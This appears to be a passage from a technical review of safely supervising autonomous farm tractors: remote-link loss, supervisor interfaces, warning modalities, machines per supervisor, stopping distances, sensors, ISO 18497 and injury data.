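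In 2021, Green, Mann and Hossain measured video delay for remotely supervised farm machines and found that it rose markedly with resolution, as Nunoo (2025) reports in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*. At the higher resolutions, the mobile network had less delay than radio where coverage was good. A supervisor trying to identify a pale shape in front of a stopped tractor can wait for a sharp picture, but somebody remotely driving the tractor through a gate may be better off with a rougher one that arrives sooner.

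The right response to a lost link depends on what the supervisor was doing:

- If a person was driving remotely, the machine has to stop by itself. One method for road vehicles turns every command into a short path that ends at a standstill. Each new command replaces the last, so the vehicle only reaches the end of a path if the commands stop arriving.
- If the machine was waiting for approval, it should stay where it is. It must never treat silence as permission.
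- If the machine was working by itself, it can continue for a limited time, as AgXeed's tractor does, provided its obstacle detection does not depend on the link.

The implement may also need to shut off when the machine stops. A sprayer, for example, has to close its nozzles, or it will overdose one patch of the crop. When the link returns, a stopped machine should wait for a new command before resuming.

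The supervisor also needs to know when the connection is lost. A frozen picture of a field looks much like live video from a parked tractor, so the screen should show how old the picture is.

### What to show the supervisor

Much of the research on supervising farm machines remotely comes from the University of Manitoba, where researchers have mostly used a simulated sprayer. Panfilov studied whether supervisors need live video. Participants watched one screen with video and another with indicators (readings of the machine's condition). By the end of the session they spent about 70% of their time looking at the indicators, and Panfilov concluded that video was less important for the task. Participants still wanted video, either all the time or on demand.

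Operators of search-and-rescue robots, by contrast, rely heavily on video. A rescue robot has to find its way through rubble, whereas a sprayer follows a planned route and its supervisor mainly has to check that it is working properly. But the time spent watching video is an imperfect measure of its importance, since one glance may be enough to confirm a blocked nozzle.

Nunoo tested the value of video more directly. Twenty people with no farming experience supervised the simulated sprayer in two sessions of about ten minutes each. In one session they had indicators and a view of the field ahead, and in the other they also had video of the left and right booms, the long arms that carry the nozzles. Each session included eight faults, such as a blocked nozzle, a low tank or a boom at the wrong height. Participants had to click when they noticed a fault and then identify it from a list.

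| Result | Without boom video | With boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Faults identified correctly | 126 of 160 | 150 of 160 |
| Mean response time | 2.86 seconds | 3.00 seconds |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 64 | 80 |

With boom video, wrong answers fell from 34 to 10. The difference in speed was not statistically significant, so Nunoo was wrong to conclude that video made responses faster. The significance test for accuracy treats the 320 answers as independent although they came from only 20 people, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The video was also prerecorded, so it never lagged or froze.

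Three-quarters of the participants wanted video on demand rather than continuously, and a quarter felt the video made the machine's status harder to understand. Together with Panfilov's results, this suggests using indicators for routine monitoring and opening the video to check a problem. Video on demand would also put less load on a rural network, especially with several machines in the field.

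Camera position affects how much the supervisor can make out. *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (Folorunsho, 2021) tested nine views of a field, filmed from a quad bike at 5 km/h with the camera at three heights (1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres) and three tilt angles (20°, 30° and 40°). Twenty-six people, five of them experienced sprayer operators, compared the views in pairs, then rated how hard it was to detect and interpret symbols on frisbees lying on the soil.

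Participants found the frisbees easiest to detect at a 30° tilt. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 4 (hard), they rated the difficulty at 1.2 on average, against 1.8 at 20° and 2.7 at 40°. Folorunsho concludes that tilt made no significant difference to these ratings, but the thesis's own analysis shows that it did. The best height is less certain. Folorunsho recommends 1.5 metres, but participants most often chose the view from 2 metres at 30°. Participants only rated the difficulty, so the results do not show how many frisbees they missed.

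A camera at this angle is better for checking the ground than for avoiding a collision. If the tilt is measured downwards from the horizontal, a camera 2 metres up at 30° points at the ground about 3.5 metres ahead. A tractor at 12 km/h reaches that point in about a second, and a video delay of 0.5 seconds would use up half of that time.

Lorenz (2023), in *Design of a Teleoperation User Interface for Shared Control*, describes a complete prototype interface for highly automated tractors, developed at the Technical University of Dresden. Lorenz starts from the problems operators face when they leave the cab. They lose touch with what the machine is doing, receive information in unfamiliar forms, work with a complex screen, and may not understand why the automation acts as it does.

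Lorenz's design draws on two methods. Knowledge engineering records what experienced operators know and how they use it. Ecological interface design displays the limits and relationships that govern the work, so that an operator can reason about an unfamiliar problem. On a sprayer, for example, the display might show the liquid left in the tank beside the area still to spray, so the supervisor could see at a glance whether the sprayer will run out before the end of the pass. Lorenz also aimed to keep the interface simple and to build on users' existing experience. A related Dresden paper, *Exploring the Concept of Goal-Oriented Human-Machine Interface Design*, deals with swarms of field robots and warns that conventional interfaces may be inadequate when one operator has to monitor several machines at once.

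### Warnings by sight, sound and touch

Even a good display doesn't help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) had participants sit in a tractor cab in the Manitoba laboratory and search the internet for answers to farming questions. Meanwhile, a second screen showed simulated machines at work, and participants had to respond to warnings about them.

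One experiment compared visual, sound and vibration warnings, each used on its own. Twenty-five people each received six warnings of every type and had to identify the sprayer's condition. They were right about 145 of 150 visual warnings, 130 of 150 sounds and 114 of 150 vibrations. The visual warning was a coloured letter that stood for the nozzle, boom or tank, while the sounds and vibrations gave the same letter in Morse code, so the result may mainly show that people read letters more easily than Morse code.

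Two other experiments combined a visual warning with either sound or vibration. The table shows how long people took to acknowledge the warnings.

| Machines and participants | Background | Visual and sound | Visual and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sprayer, 25 people | Quiet | 2.50 seconds | 2.46 seconds |
| One sprayer, the same 25 people | Tractor noise | 2.49 seconds | 2.45 seconds |
| Three machines, 25 non-farmers | Tractor noise | 5.30 seconds | 6.02 seconds |
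| Three machines, 5 farmers | Tractor noise | 5.05 seconds | 5.49 seconds |

Ezeagba concludes that vibration works best in quiet places and sound works better in noisy ones. One would expect the opposite, because noise should make a sound harder to hear. The thesis also reports that farmers preferred vibration and non-farmers preferred sound.

The figures give little support for either pattern. In the quiet condition, vibration was faster by about 35 milliseconds, the time a tractor at 12 km/h takes to travel 12 centimetres. The gap was almost the same in tractor noise, although Ezeagba found it significant only in the quiet. Sound had a larger advantage in the experiment with three machines, but that experiment was run entirely in noise, so it cannot show that noise was the reason.

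The vibration equipment also differed between the experiments. Participants wore a wristband in the experiment with one sprayer and a waist strap, which vibrated at much lower frequencies, in the one with three machines. A weaker or less familiar sensation could explain the slower responses.

The difference between farmers and non-farmers is just as doubtful. Only five farmers took part, and three of them preferred vibration. On average, the five farmers also responded faster to sound, though the difference was not significant. In the experiment with one sprayer, 76% of participants preferred vibration, and just over half of that group had farming experience.

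A sensible design would explain the warning in plain words on the screen and use sound or vibration to get the supervisor's attention. The supervisor could choose vibration when wearing ear defenders, or sound when not wearing the vibrating wristband.

The experiment with three machines, which used a modified interface from Dresden for two cultivators and a planter, also shows how long a complete decision takes. With visual and sound warnings, the non-farmers took about 5 seconds to acknowledge a warning, 5 to identify the condition and 6 to choose how urgent it was, about 16 seconds in total. A tractor at 12 km/h would travel 52 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable when a tank is running low, but a tractor with a person in its path has to stop without waiting for the supervisor.

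### How many machines one person can supervise

A simple formula gives an upper limit on the number of machines, *N*:

N = R ÷ H + 1

*R* is the average time a machine runs unaided, and *H* is the average time the supervisor spends helping it. Suppose each tractor runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While one tractor is running, the supervisor has time to help 20 ÷ 2 = 10 others, then returns to the first just as it stops, so the limit is 11 tractors. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out.

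The formula works only if the tractors call for help in turn, but real calls come at irregular times and some overlap. In the next table, the running and helping times have the same averages but vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The supervisor helps one tractor at a time while any others wait.

| Tractors | Share of the supervisor's time spent helping | Calls that find the supervisor busy | Average wait for help to begin |
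|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 9% | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 56 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 tractors, nearly four calls in five have to wait, and each tractor stands idle for about a quarter of the time instead of the tenth that the formula implies. If the tractors wait in a safe state, only work is lost, and a farmer with cheap tractors and plenty of time might accept that. With five tractors, 35% of calls come while the supervisor is busy, and even that would be far too many if a tractor keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

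Calls also tend to come in clusters. Low sun or a cloud of dust can interfere with the cameras on every tractor in a field, and a network fault can disconnect them all at once. If 11 tractors stop at the same time and each needs 2 minutes of the supervisor's attention, the last one waits 20 minutes.

Helping time is easy to underestimate because it includes recalling what the tractor was doing and sometimes driving out to it. If one call in ten needs a 30-minute trip and the rest still take 2 minutes, the average rises to 4.8 minutes, and the limit falls from 11 tractors to 5. A second worker who makes the trips would restore most of the lost capacity. The formula also leaves out time spent checking for faults that trigger no alert, and a supervisor with many reliable machines may be tempted to skip those checks.

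### Fleets in use

In May 2026, the sugar producer U.S. Sugar announced a fleet of five driverless John Deere tractors in its South Florida sugarcane fields. They can work up to 24 hours a day, using equipment and fleet software from Autonomous Solutions, Inc. The company says that one operator in a central command station "will oversee multiple vehicles at once", which may not mean all five. According to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026), the tractors prepare and cultivate land, and the company expects to extend the technology across its 255,000 acres over the next decade.

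If each intervention took 2 minutes, the formula implies that one person could supervise all five tractors as long as each ran unaided for 8 minutes between interventions. Under the random model, each tractor would have to run unaided for nearly 80 minutes for fewer than 10% of calls to come while the operator is busy. Power Progress does not report how often the tractors need help, so we can infer little from the size of the fleet about how demanding the operator's job is.

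John Deere instead lets the farmer supervise through an app. The manager who describes it in TechRadar presents it as a way to free the farmer from being tied to one machine. The farmer may be driving a combine or talking to a grain buyer when an alert arrives. The effect on the tractor is the same as if a supervisor were busy with another machine. A person supervising by phone between other jobs can probably manage fewer identical tractors than a person at a desk.

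In older orchard trials, one supervisor monitored several semi-autonomous tractors during work such as mowing and spraying. Panfilov reports that productivity was about 30% higher than with manual driving. The gain came from better route planning, steady speeds, fewer breaks and less reversing, so it reflects how well the tractors drove as much as how well one person could supervise them.

An intervention rate would be more useful to a farmer deciding how many tractors to run. A farm can measure its own rate by logging when each tractor stops, when somebody responds, when work restarts and whether anybody had to go to the tractor. It should keep separate figures for each job and for difficult conditions, because a supervisor who can manage five tractors on a clear morning may struggle with three when the sun is low and the soil is dusty.

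## Protecting workers and other vehicles in the field

A remote supervisor would respond too late to help someone who steps in front of a tractor, so the tractor has to protect people by itself, and the farm has to keep most people out of the tractor's way.

### Five layers of protection

A farm can protect people from a driverless tractor in five ways, and each makes up for some failures of the one before:

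1. Keep people out of the autonomous operating zone, the area in which the machine may work by itself. The farmer can shut gates, put up signs and tell staff which field the tractor is in.
2. Warn anyone who goes in anyway, with a flashing light and a horn that sounds before the machine moves.
3. Detect people near the machine.
4. Slow down when something ahead might be a person.
5. Stop, and disengage the implement.

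Keeping people out is easy in a fenced orchard but hard in a field with a public footpath. Workers also have good reasons to go in, such as checking seed depth. In a factory, opening the gate of a robot's cage usually stops the robot, but opening a field gate doesn't stop the tractor, so workers have to remember to pause it first.

*Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes Japanese and French test procedures that place obstacles in two zones around the machine. The machine should give a light or sound warning when someone enters the outer warning zone, and stop when someone is in the hazard zone, closer in.

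The warning zone has to be long enough for people to get clear. A worker standing in the middle of the path of a 12-metre seeder has to move 6 metres to the side, which takes about 6.3 seconds if they react in 2 seconds and walk at 1.4 m/s. A tractor at 12 km/h covers 21 metres in that time and needs another 4.4 metres to stop, so the warning should begin at least 25 metres away. A worker in ear defenders may not react at all, in which case only the later layers can help.

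### How far ahead a machine must detect someone

The distance at which a machine has to detect a person is:

D = vt + v² ÷ 2a + m

Here *v* is the machine's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the deceleration and *m* is a safety margin. The machine travels *vt* during the delay. Braking then takes *v ÷ a* seconds at an average speed of *v ÷ 2*, which gives the second term.

At 3.3 m/s (12 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the tractor travels 1.65 metres before it brakes and 2.7 metres while braking, or about 4.4 metres in total. A deceleration of 2 m/s² is fairly cautious for a tractor on its own, since the one Torrance tested stopped from 12 km/h in less than a second, which implies more than 3.3 m/s².

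A 10% downhill slope reduces braking deceleration by about 1 m/s². An unbraked trailer as heavy as the tractor halves it, because the same brakes have to stop twice the weight. Wet clay could easily halve it too. Nobody seems to have published braking tests of driverless tractors on wet ground, so the decelerations in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Speed | Deceleration | Distance before the margin |
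|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level ground | 3.3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 4.4 metres |
| Wet ground, or a heavy trailer without brakes | 3.3 m/s | 1 m/s² | 7.1 metres |
| The same trailer on a 5% downhill slope | 3.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 12.5 metres |
| Dry ground at twice the speed | 6.6 m/s | 2 m/s² | 14.2 metres |
| Dry ground after slowing down | 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.8 metres |

The safety margin added to a tractor's stopping distance can be as large as the stopping distance itself. On dry ground the tractor takes 2.15 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it covers 3 metres in that time. Allowing another 1 metre for errors in measuring the distance and half a metre of clear space makes the margin 4.5 metres, which brings the total to about 9 metres.

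A designer can also work out a safe speed from the sensor's range. With the same allowances, a sensor that is reliable only up to 8 metres limits the tractor to about 3 m/s on dry ground and 2 m/s on wet. The delay is worth measuring on the actual machine. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a British project on testing farm robots, has testers record both the reaction time and the gap left after stopping.

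### Wide implements and turns

A 12-metre-wide seeder behind a 3-metre-wide tractor sticks out 4.5 metres on each side, so someone standing well clear of the tractor's wheels may still be in the seeder's path. A single camera on the tractor's nose that covers 35° to each side views a strip only 6 metres wide at 4.4 metres ahead, and the full 12 metres only from 8.6 metres ahead. A person near the edge of the path may therefore leave the camera's view before the seeder arrives. To account for that person, the tractor needs cameras on its sides or software that records where the person was.

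Turning makes this worse in two ways. First, the outer end of a wide implement moves faster than the tractor. If the tractor turns on an 8-metre radius at 2 m/s, the outer end of the seeder is 14 metres from the centre of the turn and moves at 3.5 m/s. On dry ground the tractor would stop within 2 metres, but the end of the seeder would travel 3.5 metres.

Second, an implement mounted rigidly on the back of a tractor swings outwards when the tractor turns. If the implement is 3 metres wide and reaches 4 metres behind the rear axle, its right rear corner swings about a metre to the right as the tractor begins a left turn on a 6-metre radius. The corner could hit somebody standing beside the implement, and a camera pointed along the planned path would not detect them.

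A tall implement also blocks the view behind the tractor. Sensors at the edge of the field might help. In *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing*, researchers set up sensor stations in a triangle around part of a harvested maize field and tracked a driverless robot moving at up to 20 km/h. The robot pulled no implement and the stations were meant to track only the robot, but similar stations could perhaps detect people in a vehicle's blind spots.

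### Cameras, lidar, radar and bumpers

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures it with radio waves. A contact bumper is a padded strip that, when pressed, stops the machine. The three have different weaknesses in a field.

| Sensor | Dust | Darkness | Tall crops | Crouching or partly hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dust and a dirty lens both hide people | Needs lights, unless it senses heat | Leaves hide people | Depends on how much of the person shows and on the images used for training |
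| Lidar | Thick dust can return the strongest echo | Works | Leaves block the laser | Few pulses may hit the person |
| Radar | Little affected | Works | The crop produces echoes of its own | Gives little detail, so it may miss people |
| Contact bumper | Works | Works | Thick stems may press it | Works only on touch, and may pass over someone lying down |

*A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* rates millimetre-wave radar as reliable in rain, snow and fog. *Sem-RaDiff* (2025) reports that mud on a farm drone's sensors severely blocked the camera and lidar but barely affected the radar. However, the radar missed many objects and gave many false alarms whether it was clean or dirty. Radar's reliability in bad weather does little to protect workers if the software can't tell a person from weeds.

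Software can remove some of the dust from lidar data. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports a construction-site experiment in which a vehicle raised a dense cloud of dust in front of traffic cones and a mannequin. The dust returned weak echoes, while those from the cones and mannequin stayed strong, so a filter could delete weak echoes above ground level and keep the mannequin. A person in dark, dusty overalls might return a weaker echo than the mannequin, and the filter could then delete the person's echo along with the dust.

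Reflective clothing makes people easier for lidar to detect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle whose lidar detected the bright reflections from high-visibility vests, which everyone near it had to wear. Testers checked the emergency stop by walking up to the stationary vehicle in vests and by throwing vests at it when it was moving. The obvious weakness is that the lidar could miss a visitor who isn't wearing a vest.

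That lidar also scanned in only 16 layers, 2° apart. At 10 metres, the gap between layers is 35 cm, enough for someone lying flat to fit inside. The French procedure that Piovaccari and colleagues describe covers this case with a heated child dummy, tested both standing and lying down, whereas the standard ISO test obstacle represents a seated person.

A bumper is dependable but only suits slow machines. If it can compress by 0.3 metres, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², the robot must travel slower than about 0.9 m/s, a slow walking pace, to stop before the bumper is fully compressed.

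Most designers would combine sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of people, for unrelated reasons. A tractor that stops when either sensor detects something would miss 1 person in 400, but it would also stop for the false alarms of both. If it stopped only when both detected something, it would have fewer false stops but would miss nearly 1 person in 10. In practice the sensors often fail for related reasons, such as a cloud of dust that can blind both, so the real gain from combining them is smaller.

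Combining sensors from different manufacturers complicates this further. Yancy Yap, a safety engineer at California's workplace safety regulator, pointed out that even if lidar and cameras from different makers each pass their own tests, a regulator would still have to consider how they work together, according to the US farm news service Agri-Pulse.

### What recent tests measured

The most detailed recent figures concern distance. In *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera*, Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images taken side by side. They placed a flat grey panel of 1 square metre on a lawn at an Italian university farm in September 2025 and measured the distance to it at noon in bright sun and at about 7 p.m. under cloud. The table gives the average distance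 the camera reported with its laser off, using the setting for the most complete image.

| True distance | Noon, straight ahead | Sunset, straight ahead | Sunset, 35° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 8 metres | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| 12 metres | 13.2 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| 16 metres | 17.5 | 17.6 | 12.7 |

Readings that are too long are dangerous because the tractor then brakes late. At sunset, a tractor relying on this camera would have measured the distance to the panel 12 metres away as almost 2 metres too long. Readings that are too short, like those at the edge of the picture, cause unnecessary stops. Rossi and colleagues report errors of up to 3.5 metres, but one average in their results, taken at noon with the laser on, is 4.5 metres too long.

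Theory predicts that small matching errors between the two images grow with the square of the distance:

ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd ÷ fB

*Z* is the distance, *Δd* is the matching error, *f* is the camera's focal length and *B* is the spacing between its lenses. The same matching error therefore produces a distance error 16 times as large at 16 metres as at 4. In the field, the errors rose roughly linearly with distance beyond 8 metres. Rossi and colleagues also fitted a formula that reduced the typical error to about half a metre, though they seem to have checked it against the same readings they used to fit it.

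On its most accurate setting, the camera gave a distance for less than 1% of the panel at sunset, compared with 62% at noon, when the panel was 4 metres straight ahead. A large, still, upright panel is also an easier target than someone crouching in a crop. The tests used only one camera, so they cannot show how well a commercial tractor with several cameras would do.

Software may also be able to detect problems with a vehicle's sensors. According to *ICRA 2025*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich's robotics institute (TUM MIRMI) developed software that checks a driverless tractor's camera images for the effects of dirt, raindrops and fog. It was about 98% accurate in hazardous situations the researchers had defined in advance. A tractor could use such a check to slow down when its lens is dirty, before it fails to detect someone.

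*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) describes software that learns what an empty field looks like and flags anything unusual, so it doesn't have to recognise people. This could help it detect a person in an odd position that doesn't match any training image. The researchers trained it on 5,400 images of French rapeseed without obstacles, then tested it on 3,000 images of rapeseed and 7,800 of maize. However, the rover that took the images moved at no more than 1.2 m/s, and most of the obstacles were objects such as tarpaulins, hoses and fence posts. People appeared only occasionally, so the test is weak evidence about protecting them.

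Good performance in a formal test may not carry over to the field either. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) specifies firm, dry ground and light of 100–1,000 lux. Rossi and colleagues measured 14,000 lux at sunset and 64,000 at noon, so passing ARRNet's test would show little about performance in strong sunlight.

### When a machine stops for nothing

Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, point out that a sensor can be free of faults and still be unsuitable for detecting people. At an outdoor test stand in Germany, they record when a sensor fails to detect a child-sized dummy inside the area it should cover, and when it signals a detection although the dummy is outside that area. On a working tractor, a false detection causes an unnecessary stop that somebody has to deal with.

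Suppose a tractor stops ten times a day for 60 days, and three of the 600 stops are for people. A supervisor who clears every alert without looking will be right 99.5% of the time, and each time the tractor drives on without incident, skipping the check will seem justified. Spending 20 seconds checking each stop would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes over the season, but almost every check would feel like a waste of time.

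No published study seems to have measured how often farm supervisors clear alerts without looking. Sanchez's experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people whose alarm gave many false warnings looked out more when it sounded. But they used the alarm for only an hour, and a supervisor may work with the same tractor for years.

The best remedy is to reduce false stops without simply making the detector less sensitive. The tractor can slow down before deciding whether to stop. If a possible obstacle appears 15 metres ahead, a tractor travelling at 3.3 m/s can brake gently to 1 m/s and examine the object again from closer up. If the object is a thistle, the tractor loses about 10 seconds and doesn't alert anyone.

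Software can also wait until several images in a row show an obstacle before it stops the tractor. At ten images a second, waiting for two more adds 0.2 seconds, during which a tractor moving at 3.3 m/s travels about 0.7 metres. This is reasonable if the sensor has enough range to allow for the extra distance.

For the alerts that remain, the screen could disable the clear button until the supervisor has opened a current picture. This would only partly help, because people can open a picture without examining it. A stricter rule would prevent anyone from remotely clearing an alert for a person-shaped object. The tractor would then wait until the object moved away or somebody came to look.

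Farms should also record the cause of each stop. According to Agri-Pulse, John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, told a California advisory committee that manufacturers should record what their machines encounter and how the machines respond, including when things go well. If a farm finds that half of its false stops happen at one overgrown corner, mowing that corner is safer than adjusting the detector.

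### What ISO 18497 requires

Two parts of ISO 18497, both published in July 2024, cover the protection of workers and other vehicles in the field. ISO 18497-2 deals with obstacle protective systems, which use sensors, software and actuators to detect a person or object and prevent a collision. The standard sets out principles for detecting obstacles, defining the system's operating limits, monitoring the system and handling faults. Other clauses cover lights and sounds on machines in manual mode. Manufacturers must also tell users about safe working practices and any remaining risks.

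The document's annexes on sensor technologies, warning and hazard zones, and detection performance are "informative", which in ISO's usage means they are guidance. Its principles also apply only to hazards that a risk assessment finds significant.

In Europe, an annex matches each clause of the standard to the EU's safety requirements for machinery. For ISO 18497-2, it lists control system reliability, warnings and instructions, but marks starting, stopping and moving parts as "not covered", so a manufacturer cannot use this part alone to show that its tractor stops safely.

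ISO 18497-3, *Autonomous operating zones*, deals with keeping the machine inside its zone rather than keeping people out. It covers how the machine detects the boundary, which may be a physical barrier or a line on a map, and how the design prevents the machine from crossing it by accident. The standard does not cover the zone itself, so somebody else, usually the farmer, has to decide whether a field with a footpath or a steep ditch is suitable for a driverless tractor.

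A tractor travelling at 3.3 m/s has to start braking at least 4.4 metres before a boundary to stop in time, and earlier if its position may be wrong. A warning at the boundary is not enough for a machine without a driver, as Torrance's tractor showed when it sounded an alarm but kept turning towards a fence.

Neither part applies to forestry, public roads, or machines made before publication. A new retrofit kit on an old tractor should be covered, although the English text is ambiguous. It excludes "systems applied to agricultural machinery and tractors put into use before" the publication date, and "put into use" could describe either the systems or the tractors. The German version is clearer because it exempts systems that were themselves already in operation.

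### Working beside drivers and pickers

Layers that keep everyone away from the machine cannot work when people and machines have to be close together. The table gives a sensible way to divide control in three such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who gives commands | Who can stop what | What the machine should signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven combine and driverless grain cart | The combine driver calls the cart and sends it away | The driver can stop both; the cart can stop only itself | Its next move, on the driver's screen and with lights for people on foot |
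| Driven tractor leading a driverless one | The lead driver sets the path and speed | The lead driver can stop both; the second tractor can stop only itself | That nobody is aboard, and when it is about to start or turn |
| Small robots among fruit pickers | A picker asks for a robot, and software decides which one to send | Any picker can stop a robot within reach | Which way it is about to go, before it moves |

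A grain cart has to drive very close to the combine to collect grain, so its obstacle detection must treat the combine as an exception. The exception should cover only the combine's known outline, because software that ignored everything on that side would also ignore a person who had climbed down between the two machines. The exception should end as soon as unloading does.

The cart should always give way to the combine, because the combine driver has to follow the crop. If the cart stops for an obstacle while the combine is unloading into it, it must alert the driver at once, or the combine will pour grain on the ground. If the radio link fails, the cart should steer away from the combine and stop once it is clear. The cart arrives empty but may leave with 20 tonnes of grain, which increases its stopping distance. The software therefore has to allow more room on the way to the truck, where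 people are more likely to be on foot.

Burgers and colleagues found that cart drivers were less stressed when the steering was automatic, but those drivers were still aboard and could watch for people. If the cart has no driver, the combine driver has to look after it too, at the busiest time of year.

When one driver leads a second, driverless tractor, the driver can see what is ahead but is unlikely to notice someone who walks into the gap between the tractors. The second tractor may also work one pass to the side, over ground the lead tractor has never crossed. It therefore needs its own obstacle detection, and stop buttons that people on foot can reach.

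The two tractors must also keep far enough apart for the second to stop if the first brakes hard. If both travel at speed *v*, the smallest safe gap is:

G = vt + (v² ÷ 2)(1 ÷ a₂ − 1 ÷ a₁) + m

Here *a₁* is the leader's deceleration and *a₂* is that of the second tractor, with *a₂* no greater than *a₁*. At 3.3 m/s with a delay of 0.5 seconds, two tractors that brake equally well need a gap of 1.7 metres plus the margin. If the leader can brake at 3.3 m/s² but the second, pulling a heavy seeder, can brake at only 1 m/s², they need 5.4 metres plus the margin. A lost radio link should stop the second tractor and alert the leader's driver. People nearby also need a clear sign that the second tractor is driverless, such as a coloured beacon, because they may otherwise assume that both tractors have drivers and try to make eye contact with the second driver.

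*Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) describes a trial on a commercial strawberry farm near Lompoc, California, in which two robots carried trays for six professional pickers. Each picker pressed a button when six of the eight boxes on the tray were full, and scheduling software then sent the robots to pickers who had requested them. The pickers worked with an empty furrow between each of them and the next.

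The trial was mainly about transport, so it provides little evidence on safety. It does show that calling a robot is different from controlling it, because the picker who presses the button does not choose when the robot sets off. The robot may also pass pickers who never called it. Every picker needs a way to stop it without first finding a phone or the person who made the request.

A robot that delivers trays has to come near pickers, so it must pass them slowly rather than stop each time. At 0.5 m/s, with the same delay and braking as before, it stops in about 0.3 metres, and a bumper can protect anyone its other sensors miss. Pickers in a strawberry field are often bent over with their backs to the robot, whereas the dummies in ARRNet's detection test are upright and 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall. A test for this job should include people crouching between the rows. The robot should also make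 a quiet sound as it approaches and pause before moving off, so that a picker reaching for a tray has time to pull back.

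## Assessing risk with few injury data

Engineers cannot measure a driverless tractor's injury rate in a short test, as they can its stopping distance, because serious injuries are rare and driverless tractors are new. They instead start from accidents with conventional tractors and work out what would change with no driver in the cab.

### How people die in tractor accidents

HSE, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, provisionally puts the 2025/26 death rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing at 8.09 per 100,000 workers, compared with 0.37 across all industries. It reports that 29 people died, including members of the public, and that moving or overturning vehicles killed eight of them.

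National figures for the United States are older but more detailed. Of the 146 workers who died in incidents involving tractors in 2018, 62 died in off-road vehicle incidents, which include overturns, and 25 in road accidents. Another 38 died after being struck by equipment or other objects, and 8 after being caught or crushed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *146 fatal work injuries involving tractors occurred in 2018*, 2020).

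Purdue University's *2024 Indiana Farm Fatality Summary with Historical Overview* (2025) lists 28 deaths and attributes 12 to tractors. Eleven entries mention a tractor: seven overturns, two collisions with road vehicles, one fall and one run-over. The twelfth death is probably one of the run-overs by other equipment.

Even these records are incomplete and inconsistent. Four of the Indiana entries give no more detail than "Farming incident". The summary also puts the number of deaths in 2023 at 15 in some places and 8 in others, apparently because it mixes the state labour department's count with Purdue's own. The rise in deaths in 2024 is therefore either 87% or 250%.

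The table shows how removing the driver would affect each type of accident.

| Accident | Effect of removing the driver | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor overturns | Prevents the driver's death | The tractor could still hit somebody on foot |
| Driver falls from a moving tractor | Prevents it during driverless work | People still climb on and off at handovers |
| Tractor runs over somebody on foot | Could help or harm | The outcome depends on how well the tractor detects people |
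| Implement or PTO catches somebody | Little change | Somebody still has to clear blockages |
| Tractor collides with a road vehicle | No change | A person still drives on the road |
| Machine restarts while somebody is working on it | Could add deaths | Software or a distant supervisor may give the command |

The largest reduction in harm would come from preventing overturns, but replacing an older tractor that lacks a protective frame with any new one would achieve part of this, whether or not the new one needed a driver. Purdue notes that these frames have been required on new tractors since 1985 and names older tractors without one as a key hazard.

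Entanglement is harder to prevent. WorkSafe Queensland's *Workplace incident* reports that a vegetable harvester behind a tractor seriously injured a worker's legs in January 2026. Taking the driver out of the cab would not obviously have prevented this. Farmers Weekly's *Tractor driver died after safety lapses, inquest hears* describes a driver who was probably standing on a conveyor belt when a blockage cleared and the machine restarted. A colleague went to check because the tractor had not moved for about 20 minutes. A remote supervisor might have mistaken this for a routine stop.

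In *Analysis of Injuries Caused by Machines in Agriculture*, Sullivan, Aby and Weichelt estimate that full automation would have prevented 31% of the deaths in the machine categories they had validated (95% confidence interval 25–39%). They used AgInjuryNews, a database of news and other public reports, because federal figures often lack detail about the machine.

That interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for mistaken judgements about which deaths automation would prevent. The database matched federal figures fairly well on which machines were involved, but much less well on how people died, which the estimate depends on. The estimate also leaves out any deaths that automation might add, so 31% is not a forecast of how far deaths would fall.

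### Why automated machines have almost no record

According to Agri-Pulse, a California advisory committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in the state or abroad, mainly because accident reports do not distinguish them from conventional tractors. Staff at the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (OSHSB, 2019) had already noted that accident data and reliability statistics were not readily available.

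Injuries involving automatic steering are even harder to identify in the records, because a tractor with a driver in the seat looks conventional. If the tractor hits somebody while the driver is watching the seeder, an investigator may have to examine its electronic log to find out whether the driver or the automatic system was steering. AgWeb's *How Can Agricultural-Related Work Injuries Help Inform Safety Measures in the Future?* explains that many US farms are also too small for the usual duty to report injuries.

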